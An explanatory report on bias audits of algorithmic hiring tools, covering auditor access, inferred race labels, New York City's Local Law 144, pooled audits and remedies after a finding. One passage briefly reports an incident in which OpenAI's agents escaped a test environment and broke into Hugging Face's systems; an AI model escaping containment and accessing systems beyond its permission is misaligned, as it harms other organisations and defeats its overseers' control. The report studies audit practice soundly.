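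But when the researchers derived the direction from a different set of texts, the score of 20 fell to about 5. They attribute the drop to the two directions coming from different layers of the model and having different scales. The query test was even less stable. When the prompt stated the defendant's race outright, the model convicted black defendants about 15 points less often. An auditor could reasonably use an internal test to decide where to investigate further, but shouldn't report its score as an estimate of how many people the model treats unfairly.

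When an auditor measures a gap between groups, more queries usually help more than access to the model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models with different gaps between two groups, then trained other networks to estimate those gaps. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 typically reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, and the auditor can already see the outputs. The models were tiny and the data artificial, so the exact figures won't apply to a commercial hiring tool.

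Developers resist deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their tests through an interface that never releases the model's weights, or write the tests using a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements. These arrangements can still leave an auditor with very little access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

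### Checking answers against real use

According to Cen and Alur, one advantage of auditing software is that a model's answers reflect how it would behave in practice, whereas a hiring manager who knows about the audit can pretend to be fair. But the company running the model could give the auditor a different version, or handle test cases differently from real ones. A mismatch can also be unintentional, for instance if the auditor tests the standard settings and the employer has changed them.

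Such a mismatch is hard to detect from the answers alone. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes returned the model's answer to a different but similar input. A detector given only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance. Given the model's raw scores and all its internal layers, it ranked a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one only about 69% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

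The auditor can check that its copy of the system matches the deployed one by picking past decisions at random from the deployer's logs, submitting the same inputs to the copy and comparing the results. If 1% of the real decisions differ from the copy's, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so for them the auditor has to compare how often each result occurs over repeated runs.

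The logs may be incomplete, so the auditor should compare the number of entries with another count, such as the number of rejection emails sent.

### Who belongs to which group?

An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who is in them, and many organisations don't have this information. The best source is usually what people say about themselves, but some decline to answer, and they may differ from those who answer.

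Sometimes the law prevents an organisation from asking people their race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, explain that US lenders generally may not collect an applicant's race, except for mortgages, where another law requires them to. Regulators have therefore inferred race from surnames and addresses, notably in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether guesses could justify the serious penalties in these cases. Draft insurance rules in Colorado and guidance in New York State also contemplate inferring race.

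The usual method of estimating an applicant's race from their surname and neighbourhood multiplies two numbers for each race: the share of people with that surname who are of that race, and the share of people of that race who live in that neighbourhood. Suppose 60% of people with the applicant's surname are white and 40% are black, and 0.01% of all white people and 0.04% of all black people live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The products are 0.006% for white and 0.016% for black, so the estimated chance that the applicant is black is 0.016 ÷ (0.006 + 0.016), or 73%. The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false when relatives live near one another.

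Errors in the labels can hide a disparity or exaggerate it. Take 800 white applicants, of whom 50% advance, and 200 black applicants, of whom 38% advance:

| Labels | Black applicants' rate | White applicants' rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 50% | 0.76 |
| 80 black applicants labelled white and 40 white applicants labelled black, at random | 41% | 49% | 0.84 |
| 80 black applicants labelled white, all from richer areas where 50% of black applicants advance | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |

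Random errors mix the groups and make them look more alike. In this example they raise the ratio above the four-fifths threshold, although 88% of the labels are correct. In the last row, the inference mislabels only the more successful black applicants, so those it labels correctly are less successful than the group as a whole. Xin and colleagues found both kinds of distortion when they combined North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, with local car-insurance prices.

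New York City's rules forbid inferred labels in its mandatory audits, so anyone whose race or sex is unknown is left out of the comparison. This avoids the errors above but can leave too few people to test. A sensible compromise is to use inferred labels to decide whether to examine a system more closely, and to base findings on what people report about themselves.

Missing labels can also affect which correction an auditor recommends, but so can the random seed. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, hid labels in US census data and found that the recommended correction changed in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. An auditor who recommends one method over another should therefore report how often a rerun would change the recommendation. Tomar used complete labels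 to measure the gaps between groups, so the experiment doesn't show how far missing labels distort an impact ratio.

Privacy law may also stop an organisation from giving the labels to an outside auditor, as the EU's amended AI Act does. An employer can still ask about race and sex on a separate form and keep the answers from recruiters. It can then run the auditor's calculations itself and hand over only totals, as Amsterdam did for the journalists. Totals for very small groups can still reveal individual results. For example, "0 of 3" shows that all three people were rejected, so the auditor may need to merge or withhold such groups.

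### Auditing without permission

Outsiders can test some systems without the owner's consent, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with commercial face-analysis software. Outside auditors can also set up accounts for imaginary users, or ask real users to donate records of what a system showed them. Diakopoulos prefers donated data where it is available, because it reflects real use. Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, don't count work without formal access as auditing, though they accept that it can expose flaws and force companies to act. Their definition suits an audit meant to certify compliance with a law, but it seems too narrow for bias audits in general, since a company with something to hide is the least likely to grant formal access.

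Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, note that researchers who probe AI models risk legal threats or losing their access. In the twelve evaluation projects they studied in Africa, teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, funding or model access had at most partial independence. A developer may be able to stop a bias study it dislikes by closing the researchers' accounts, without taking legal action.

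Proposed legal "safe harbours" would protect outside researchers who act in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want the protection to apply only to researchers who follow established good practice, and they want to avoid a gap in liability, such as when a careless tester harms someone and nobody has to pay. To be much use, a safe harbour would have to protect researchers from account closures as well as lawsuits.

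It is hard to decide who counts as acting in good faith. A developer can exclude its critics if it makes that decision, but if nobody makes it, a competitor copying the model could claim to be auditing it. A regulator could set simple conditions, such as a limit on the number of queries, no collection of other people's personal data, and a duty to publish the method. Testing hiring tools with fake applications also wastes employers' time and could take interview places from real people. Requiring developers to provide test accounts would avoid that. The EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers special access to large online platforms, is a partial precedent, though it wasn't written for hiring tools.

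### What the report should contain

A reader should be able to tell from the report what the auditor examined, repeat the arithmetic and judge whether the result still applies.

| Item | Why it belongs in the report |
|---|---|
| System version and settings | A new model or cut-off can change the result |
| Dates of the decisions and the audit | Readers can see which later changes the audit missed |
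| Population | A result for office jobs may not hold for warehouse jobs |
| Data source and access | Readers can judge whether the auditee could have selected or altered the evidence |
| Criterion, and the date the auditor fixed it | An auditor who chooses a measure after seeing the data can choose a flattering one |
| Results, with counts and uncertainty | Anyone can recalculate a ratio from the counts |
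| Missing data | The people with no recorded group may change the answer |
| Exclusions, with reasons | Leaving out one bad month can hide a disparity |
| Limits | Readers need to know what nobody tested, and what changes would make the result out of date |
| Recommendations | The auditee needs to know what to do next |
| Signature and statement of independence | A named person is responsible if the report is false |

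Lam and colleagues would let the auditee review a draft, but only to point out factual errors and important omissions. They work with BABL AI, a firm that audits hiring tools under New York's law, so they have practical experience and a commercial interest. They prefer that the auditee run the tests and the auditor check the evidence, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation, because they argue that an auditor can't be impartial about its own tests. That is a fair point, but this also lets the auditee choose the tests, and they accept that direct testing by the auditor may guard better against rubber-stamping.

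One set of criteria for hiring audits goes beyond ratios and requires the auditee to justify what it counts as a favourable outcome, name someone responsible for bias and carry out a risk assessment. In an example given with the criteria, a tool lists candidates over several pages, and recruiters mostly contact people on the first page. The auditor then has to consider who reaches that page, because ratios based on the scores alone could miss the effect of page placement.

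### A model finding

Public-sector auditors commonly set out a finding in five parts. The *criterion* is the standard the system should meet, and the *condition* is what the auditor found. The *cause* explains the difference between them, the *effect* is the harm, and the *recommendation* is a way to remove the cause. The cause is the hardest part to establish, but without it the auditee may correct the wrong thing.

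Here is a finding for an imaginary employer:

> **Finding 1. The CV screener advanced women at a lower rate than men.** *Scope.* We examined version 4.2 at a cut-off score of 70, using applications for customer-service jobs from 1 January to 30 June 2026 that we took directly from the hiring software. We excluded 85 people who withdrew before the tool scored them. *Criterion.* Under the employer's policy of 1 December 2025, the observed selection rate for each sex must be at least 80% of the higher rate. *Condition.* The screener advanced 500 of 1,000 men (50%) and 380 of 1,000 women (38%). The impact ratio is 0.76 (95% confidence interval about 0.69 to 0.84). A further 150 applicants did not state their sex, and 60 of them advanced. Depending on their sex, the ratio for all applicants could be as low as 0.66 or as high as 0.90. *Cause.* The developer's documentation shows that the screener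 deducts points for career breaks of more than six months, and paired test CVs confirmed this. In the applications we examined, 400 women and 100 men had such breaks. The screener advanced 14% of applicants with a break and 54% of those without, and these rates were the same for both sexes. The employer gave us no evidence that a break predicts poor performance. *Effect.* If women had advanced at the men's rate, 120 more of them would have reached the next stage. *Recommendation.* Within 60 days, the head of recruitment should remove the deduction or show that it is relevant to the job. We should then repeat the measurement on new applications.

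To write this finding, the auditor needed decision logs for the counts, the developer's documents for the scoring rule, and queries to the system for the confirmation. With only a spreadsheet of results, the auditor could have written the condition and the effect but not the cause.

The wording of the criterion matters because the confidence interval includes 0.8. If the true rates for men and women were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a million times, so the difference between them is not in doubt. It is less certain that the screener's long-run ratio is below 0.8. The employer in the example has breached its policy because the policy covers the observed rates. If the policy covered the long-run ratio instead, the auditor would have to say that the evidence suggests a breach but does not establish one.

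The range of 0.66 to 0.90 is deliberately extreme. The figure would be 0.90 only if all 60 unlabelled people who advanced were women and all 90 who were rejected were men, which is very unlikely. The finding also doesn't establish that the employer discriminated unlawfully, since a court would still have to consider whether the deduction is job-related.

### Who should read the report?

Lam and colleagues write that the results and procedures of most audits go unpublished, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. They want the results of every audit published, at least in a restricted form. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

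Full publication gives rejected applicants, journalists and rival auditors the most information. The usual objection, that it would expose trade secrets, is weak for most of the model finding, because the counts, the ratio and the interval reveal nothing about how the screener works. The cause is more sensitive, because if the auditor published the exact deduction for a career break, competitors would learn a little about the model and applicants would learn to disguise their breaks. A public version could disclose that the screener penalises breaks but omit the number of points.

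If an auditee can redact anything non-public, as OpenAI could, it can remove the finding itself. Limiting the grounds for redaction to ones like those in the evaluators' open letter would help, but the auditor or a regulator should also approve each redaction. The public version should mark each gap and give the reason for it.

Lawsuits are a more serious worry for many employers. Barach cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of people to pursue age-discrimination claims over automated screening. A claimant's lawyer would want to quote in court a sentence like the one in the model finding about the lack of evidence for the deduction. An employer that expects this may ask for vaguer wording or avoid a voluntary audit.

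Some organisations commission the audit through their lawyers, hoping that legal privilege will keep it confidential. In the US, privilege generally protects communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A claimant might still get the application records and calculate the ratio of 0.76, but never see the auditor's explanation of it. Publishing the report usually ends this protection. An employer that has to publish can therefore keep two documents, a factual audit report and separate legal advice about what the results mean.

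Legislators could go further and bar claimants from using a voluntary audit in court if the organisation corrects the bias by a deadline. This would encourage honest audits, but the 120 women in the example might lose their best evidence. The case for this bar is weaker for compulsory audits, because the employer can't avoid the risk by skipping the audit.

Confidential reporting to a regulator protects trade secrets and makes it less risky to be candid, though a court may still be able to order the report's release. It can work if the regulator has power and uses it. In Gujarat, factories cut their pollution when the regulator began to receive honest reports. But applicants can't challenge a result they never see, and outsiders can't tell whether the regulator has read the report.

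For hiring tools, the public report could reasonably include the version, dates, criterion, counts, ratios, intervals, missing data, auditor's name and, in general terms, the cause. The regulator would receive the full report, including the exact scoring rules and the test cases. Small employers' public reports would reveal less, because they would have to combine several years of data or withhold results for some groups to protect individuals.

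## What did New York City's compulsory bias audits produce?

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring tools. Researchers have found only a few dozen audit reports, many of them hard to interpret, and the reports don't show whether hiring in the city has become fairer.

### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion. It covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's opinion.

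The law covers early screening, even if a person makes the final choice. It does not cover searching a CV database for people to invite to apply, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The job must be at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one.

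An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor, and the city does not approve or list auditors. The vendor can also arrange the audit, but the employer must make sure it happens.

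The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for each combination of the two, which makes 23 ratios. The auditor can leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law requires no figures on age or disability.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice and say which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

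The law sets no maximum disparity and does not require an employer that finds a disparity to act on it. The city's rules give an invented example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Of 16 Hispanic men, 12 get a high score, compared with 3 of 12 Asian women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.33. The groups are so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.92, but even with thousands of applicants the employer could publish that ratio and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles complaints under the city's own anti-discrimination law.

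### Scores above the median

Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. The auditor of such a tool calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, and uses those shares in place of selection rates. One audit can then cover employers with different cut-offs.

Gerchick and colleagues object that the median is unrealistic, because employers set their own cut-offs. A strict cut-off widens the relative gap between groups, as in the earlier bell-curve example. If two equally large groups have averages only a fifth of a standard deviation apart, about 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the other score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.85. If the employer sets a cut-off that only 10% of the higher-scoring group reaches, about 7% of the other group reaches it, and the ratio is 0.69. The published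 audit would show a ratio above the four-fifths threshold, although the tool's ratio in use is well below it. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores.

### Why so few employers publish an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audits a few months after enforcement began. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit report. The rate among employers in general may be lower, because the sample included employers found in a pilot search for audits.

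The 95% of employers for whom the students found no audit may not all have been breaking the law. Some won't have used a tool the law covers, some may have been waiting for an auditor, and others may have put the report where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or was never subject to it.

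The cause is that employers decide whether the law applies to them. Suppose two employers buy the same CV screener. One gives its score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and gives experience and a skills test 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives experience 40%, and the score and the skills test 30% each, so it doesn't need one. Applicants can't see these weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool is exempt. The researchers emailed employers to check their results. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

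Discretion may also explain why the published results looked so good. Of 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. The audited tools may really have produced so few large disparities, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hid bad results, but they identified one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories.

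The risk of lawsuits gives an employer with a bad result a clear motive to hide it. A discrimination case could cost much more than the maximum fine for a full year of violations, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 and which the city may never impose.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, as a single report can cover several tools or jobs. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Some of that software probably falls outside the law, so this gap doesn't measure lawbreaking either.

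In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is a share of audits, so it can't be compared directly with the nine low ratios out of 386. If each of an audit's 23 ratios had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would have at least one low ratio. Many of the 23 groups are also small, so some low ratios will be due to chance.

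The bigger problem is that readers often can't tell what an audit measured. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used test data, which the city allows when there are too few real records. The city has no quality requirements for test data. Some auditors gave imaginary applicants random scores, which will show little disparity regardless of how the tool scores real applicants. Another audit used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

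Auditors can also pool records from several employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to share results from the same analyses. The rules permit this if each employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool before. But a job applicant who reads one of these reports often can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted it.

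Comparing results from year to year is even harder, because some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly. The researchers found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have skipped the yearly audit, or they may have stopped using the tool and no longer needed one.

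Basic details were often missing or wrong. For 86% of audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to publish. They couldn't identify the job for 62%, though the law doesn't require employers to disclose it. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible, because the city's formula divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Auditors evidently made different choices about which groups to include in the comparison.

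One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic details were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### How missing data can hide a disparity

In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, so the auditor left them out of the ratios. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, and rejects another 100 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. The published ratio is 0.90, but the true ratio depends on who the 100 were:

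| The 100 rejected applicants of unrecorded sex | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 200 of 400 (50%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.90 |
| 50 men and 50 women | 200 of 450 (44%) | 180 of 450 (40%) | 0.90 |
| 23 men and 77 women | 200 of 423 (47%) | 180 of 477 (38%) | Just under 0.80 |
| All women | 200 of 400 (50%) | 180 of 500 (36%) | 0.72 |

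Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation for the audits that gave the number of unlabelled applicants. If all of those applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool rejected them all, 70% of the impact ratios would be below 0.8. This worst case is very unlikely to be true of every group. When the researchers instead assumed that the unlabelled applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the share that could be below 0.8 fell to 28%.

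They also want auditors to publish the selection rate for unlabelled applicants, which the law doesn't require. In the example, the tool advanced 47.5% of the applicants whose sex was known and none of the others. That gap would be an obvious reason to investigate, but the published summary would show only that 100 applicants were of unknown sex.

### Good averages, biased jobs

Even complete data can mislead if the auditor combines different jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that recommended applicants based on how they played online games. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

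The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests. By this standard, 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data on black applicants had an adverse impact on them, and 5.3% of 883 positions had one on Asian applicants. If pymetrics had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

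The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), says that 26% of black applicants applied to the affected positions. In the paper, 26% is the share of black applicants' applications, and the share of people who applied to at least one such position is higher, at 31%. The summary explains how averages can hide bias by imagining a tool that favours black applicants for warehouse jobs and disadvantages them for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

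| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 of 500 (60%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 1.20 |
| Finance | 150 of 500 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.90 |

The pymetrics data end in December 2022, before the city began enforcing its law, so the study doesn't show that any particular New York audit missed a bias. But the city allows auditors to make the same kind of pooled calculation, and under its guide employers can pool their data even if they used the tool for different types of jobs. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to measure each position separately, as US employment standards already call for.

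An employer that relies on a pooled audit could therefore face a claim over a single job. Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, says in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that the legal exposure "sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". Vendors may face claims too, since the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law.

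Many jobs attract too few applicants to be tested separately. Fewer than half of the pymetrics positions had enough data on black applicants to test. A sensible audit would report large jobs individually and combine small ones only with similar jobs. The study covers just one vendor, whose games may not resemble other screening tools, and the researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the work. Their results are grounds for investigating these positions, but don't establish that any employer broke the law.

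The study also found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, more than the researchers would expect if each decision were independent. New York's ratios can't detect this problem because they compare groups, so an audit could find no disparity even if the same people were never recommended.

### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how well the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Some companies may have had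 more than one problem, and 32 is too few to estimate how many employers in the city break the law. But the comparison suggests that the city's checks missed most of the problems.

The city relies mainly on complaints, and it had received only two. When the state's auditors made 12 test calls to report a problem, only three reached the right place. Even if every call did, the city might not get many complaints, because it asks people for the name and type of the tool, which many applicants won't know.

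Mayuga (2025), who ran the department, had told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department lacked expertise in AI and discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap. Mayuga described its approach as "education-first" and said it had not received many complaints. The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because most of the test calls were misrouted.

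DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it advises employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. DCI sells these audits, so it benefits if employers expect stronger enforcement. In August 2026, the city's page on the law, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still had no notice newer than 2023.

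The City of New York passed a related law, *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which took effect early that year. It orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them, but sets no deadline for completing the study. It does not amend Local Law 144.

### Was the law a useful first step?

Defenders of Local Law 144 can fairly say that the city had few earlier laws to draw on. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws in the world to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm. The law created demand for a new kind of auditor, and Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 of them. It also made enough information public for researchers to find flaws in the audits, which they could not have done if the reports had gone only to clients.

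Despite their criticisms, Wright and colleagues conclude that the law is achieving some "first steps". They think its most likely benefit is inside companies, where employers have to measure their results, discuss what their tools do and decide whether they need them. One employer told them that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but used them elsewhere. This benefit is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of employers' own accounts.

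Having no pass mark also has some merit. With 23 ratios per audit and many small groups, a rule that every ratio must reach 0.8 would fail many fair tools by chance. It would also give employers another reason to claim that their tool is exempt. But the city could require an employer to investigate a low ratio without automatically banning the tool.

Other weaknesses would be easier to correct. Wright and colleagues propose extending the law to any tool that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file each audit with the city before using the tool, and that the city publish all the reports in one place. Employers could then no longer replace an old audit without anyone noticing, and the city could see which audits were overdue.

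Even with these changes, applicants would still need to know how a screening tool's bias compares with that of human recruiters. An employer that gives up its tool goes back to human recruiters, who may be more or less biased, and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

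## What should happen after an audit flags bias?

The imaginary employer whose CV screener advanced 50% of men and 38% of women, a ratio of 0.76, could file the audit report and keep using the screener unchanged. A remedy process is meant to prevent this. It is an agreed series of steps from a finding to a verified correction, with someone responsible, a deadline and consequences for missing it. An employer should settle these steps before the audit starts, because once the results arrive, everyone involved knows what they stand to lose from each step.

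### From a finding to a verified correction

| Step | What the employer does | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the severity | Rates the finding as serious, because about 20 women a month miss the next stage | Staff correct the easiest problems first |
| Name an owner | Makes the head of recruitment responsible | Employer and developer each wait for the other |
| Set a deadline | Allows 60 days | Other work keeps taking priority |
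| Take an interim measure | Has a person reread rejected applications that show a career break | About 40 more women miss out during the 60 days |
| Find the cause | Confirms that the screener deducts points for career breaks | The correction may address the wrong problem |
| Choose a correction | Compares several versions of the screener | The first idea wins, even if another would work better |
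| Retest on new data | Measures the next 1,000 men and 1,000 women | A correction that works only on old data passes |
| Have the auditor confirm | Gives the auditor the new decision logs | The head of recruitment grades their own work |
| Compensate people | Contacts applicants whom the deduction excluded | Only future applicants benefit |
| Close or escalate | Asks a senior manager outside recruitment to decide | The finding stays open for years or quietly disappears |

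The severity grade should reflect how many people the bias affects, how badly it hurts them and whether anyone can undo the harm. A risk score that wrongly keeps 10 people in jail each month needs a faster response than a hiring screener that wrongly denies 20 people an interview. The grade can automatically determine the deadline and the interim measure, which reduces disputes over both.

The owner needs the power to make the change. In this case the head of recruitment can move the cut-off score, but only the developer can remove the deduction. The employer's contract should oblige the developer to help correct any bias the audit finds. Without that obligation, the owner's only real threat is to stop using the tool.

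Pausing the tool is the safest interim measure for the people it rejects, but it sends the work back to recruiters, who may be biased too. The employer could instead restrict the tool, for example by letting it advance people but not reject them. The screener rejected 430 people with career breaks in six months, or about 72 a month, so human reviewers would need only about 12 hours a month to reread their applications at ten minutes each. The reviewers shouldn't see the score, since the hospital doctors who saw patients' risk scores may not have corrected any of the model's mistakes. They should reread applications with breaks from men as well as women, so that the same rule covers everyone.

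Sometimes the employer will think the finding is wrong. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of very large online platforms, requires the platform and its auditor to agree in writing on how they will resolve disputes. The auditor attaches that agreement to the report. A similar clause would suit a hiring audit, provided that a dispute doesn't suspend the interim measure. Otherwise, the employer's easiest response would be to dispute every finding. Someone above the owner also has to hear the dispute. A board committee like the one in the White House accord could do this.

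### Which correction?

The right correction depends on the cause.

| Correction | Likely effect | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New target | Large, if the old target was a poor measure of what matters | New labels, retraining and testing | The new target may have its own bias |
| Better data | Fewer errors for a group with few examples | Slow and often expensive collection | Little benefit if the labels themselves are biased |
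| Constraint in training | A smaller gap on whichever measure the developer chooses | Retraining, and often some accuracy | The gap may return or reverse with new applicants |
| New cut-off for everyone | Usually modest | Easy to change, but a lower one means more people to assess | More unsuitable people get through |
| Withdrawal | Ends the tool's own bias at once | The employer loses the tool's savings | The replacement may be more biased |

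The hospital risk score, for example, needed to predict something other than cost, because more data on black patients would only have made its predictions of their costs more accurate.

A constraint changes what the model tries to achieve. An ordinary model learns by reducing its prediction errors. With a constraint, the developer has it reduce

prediction error + λ × gap between the groups' selection rates

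If λ is zero, the gap has no effect on the model. A higher λ allows more errors in exchange for a smaller gap. The formula doesn't specify how the gap should shrink. A screener that advanced 380 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women would have a perfect ratio of 1.0, but no woman would be better off and 120 more men would miss out. The employer should therefore check both selection rates as well as the ratio. The bias can also reverse once the model is in use, as it did in Amsterdam after the city used a related technique, reweighting its training data.

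Lowering the cut-off for everyone usually raises the impact ratio, but it can require many more interviews. In the earlier bell-curve example, raising the ratio from 0.42 to 0.62 means interviewing about three and a half times as many people, and the ratio is still below 0.8.

The hiring case is simpler to fix because the screener contains an explicit rule that the developer can delete. If a model had learned the penalty from past decisions, deleting the career-break input might not be enough, since the model could infer the break from employment dates. The auditor should repeat the paired CV test after the change to check that a break no longer lowers the score.

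### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

An employer can search for a less discriminatory alternative in five steps:

1. Decide what the tool is for and how to measure success, such as the share of people it advances who go on to do the job well.
2. Decide how much worse on that measure an alternative may be.
3. Build many versions, changing the inputs, the target, the training method or the cut-off.
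4. Measure each version's success and impact ratio on applications that nobody used to build it.
5. Choose the version with the smallest disparity within the limit, and test it again on a separate set of applications.

The last test is necessary because the best of 50 versions probably owes part of its lead to luck.

Suppose the employer in the example tries three alternatives on its stored applications, with these invented results:

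| Version | People who would do the job well, per 100 advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current screener | 70 | 0.76 |
| No deduction for career breaks | 70 | 0.90 |
| No deduction, and no extra credit for experience beyond three years | 69 | 0.95 |
| No work history at all | 61 | 0.99 |

Removing the deduction is an easy decision because it has no downside that the employer can measure. Removing all work history is hard to justify, since nine fewer people in every 100 would do the job well. The third version is difficult to decide on because it appears one point worse than the second, but with 1,000 people to judge each version by, the margin of error on that difference is about four points either way. To reliably detect a real one-point difference, the employer would need about 33,000 people per version if it judged each on separate people.

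US employment law doesn't specify how much accuracy an employer must give up to reduce a disparity. A reasonable rule is that an employer shouldn't keep a measurable disparity to avoid a loss of accuracy too small to measure. The rule needs an exception for jobs in which one bad decision can kill someone, because a one-point loss matters much more when hiring pilots than when hiring customer-service staff. Setting the limit in advance stops the employer from seeing the results and then deciding that any loss is too large.

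The measure of accuracy can itself be wrong. If supervisors rate women unfairly, a fairer screener will look less accurate when the employer compares it with those ratings.

The employer also has no performance records for people it rejected, so the figures in the table depend on assumptions about how they would have performed. It could replace some of those assumptions with evidence by advancing a random sample of rejected applicants with career breaks and recording how the ones it hires perform. Even then, it can't prove that no better version exists, but it can record which versions it tried and why it rejected them, so that an auditor can judge whether the search was serious.

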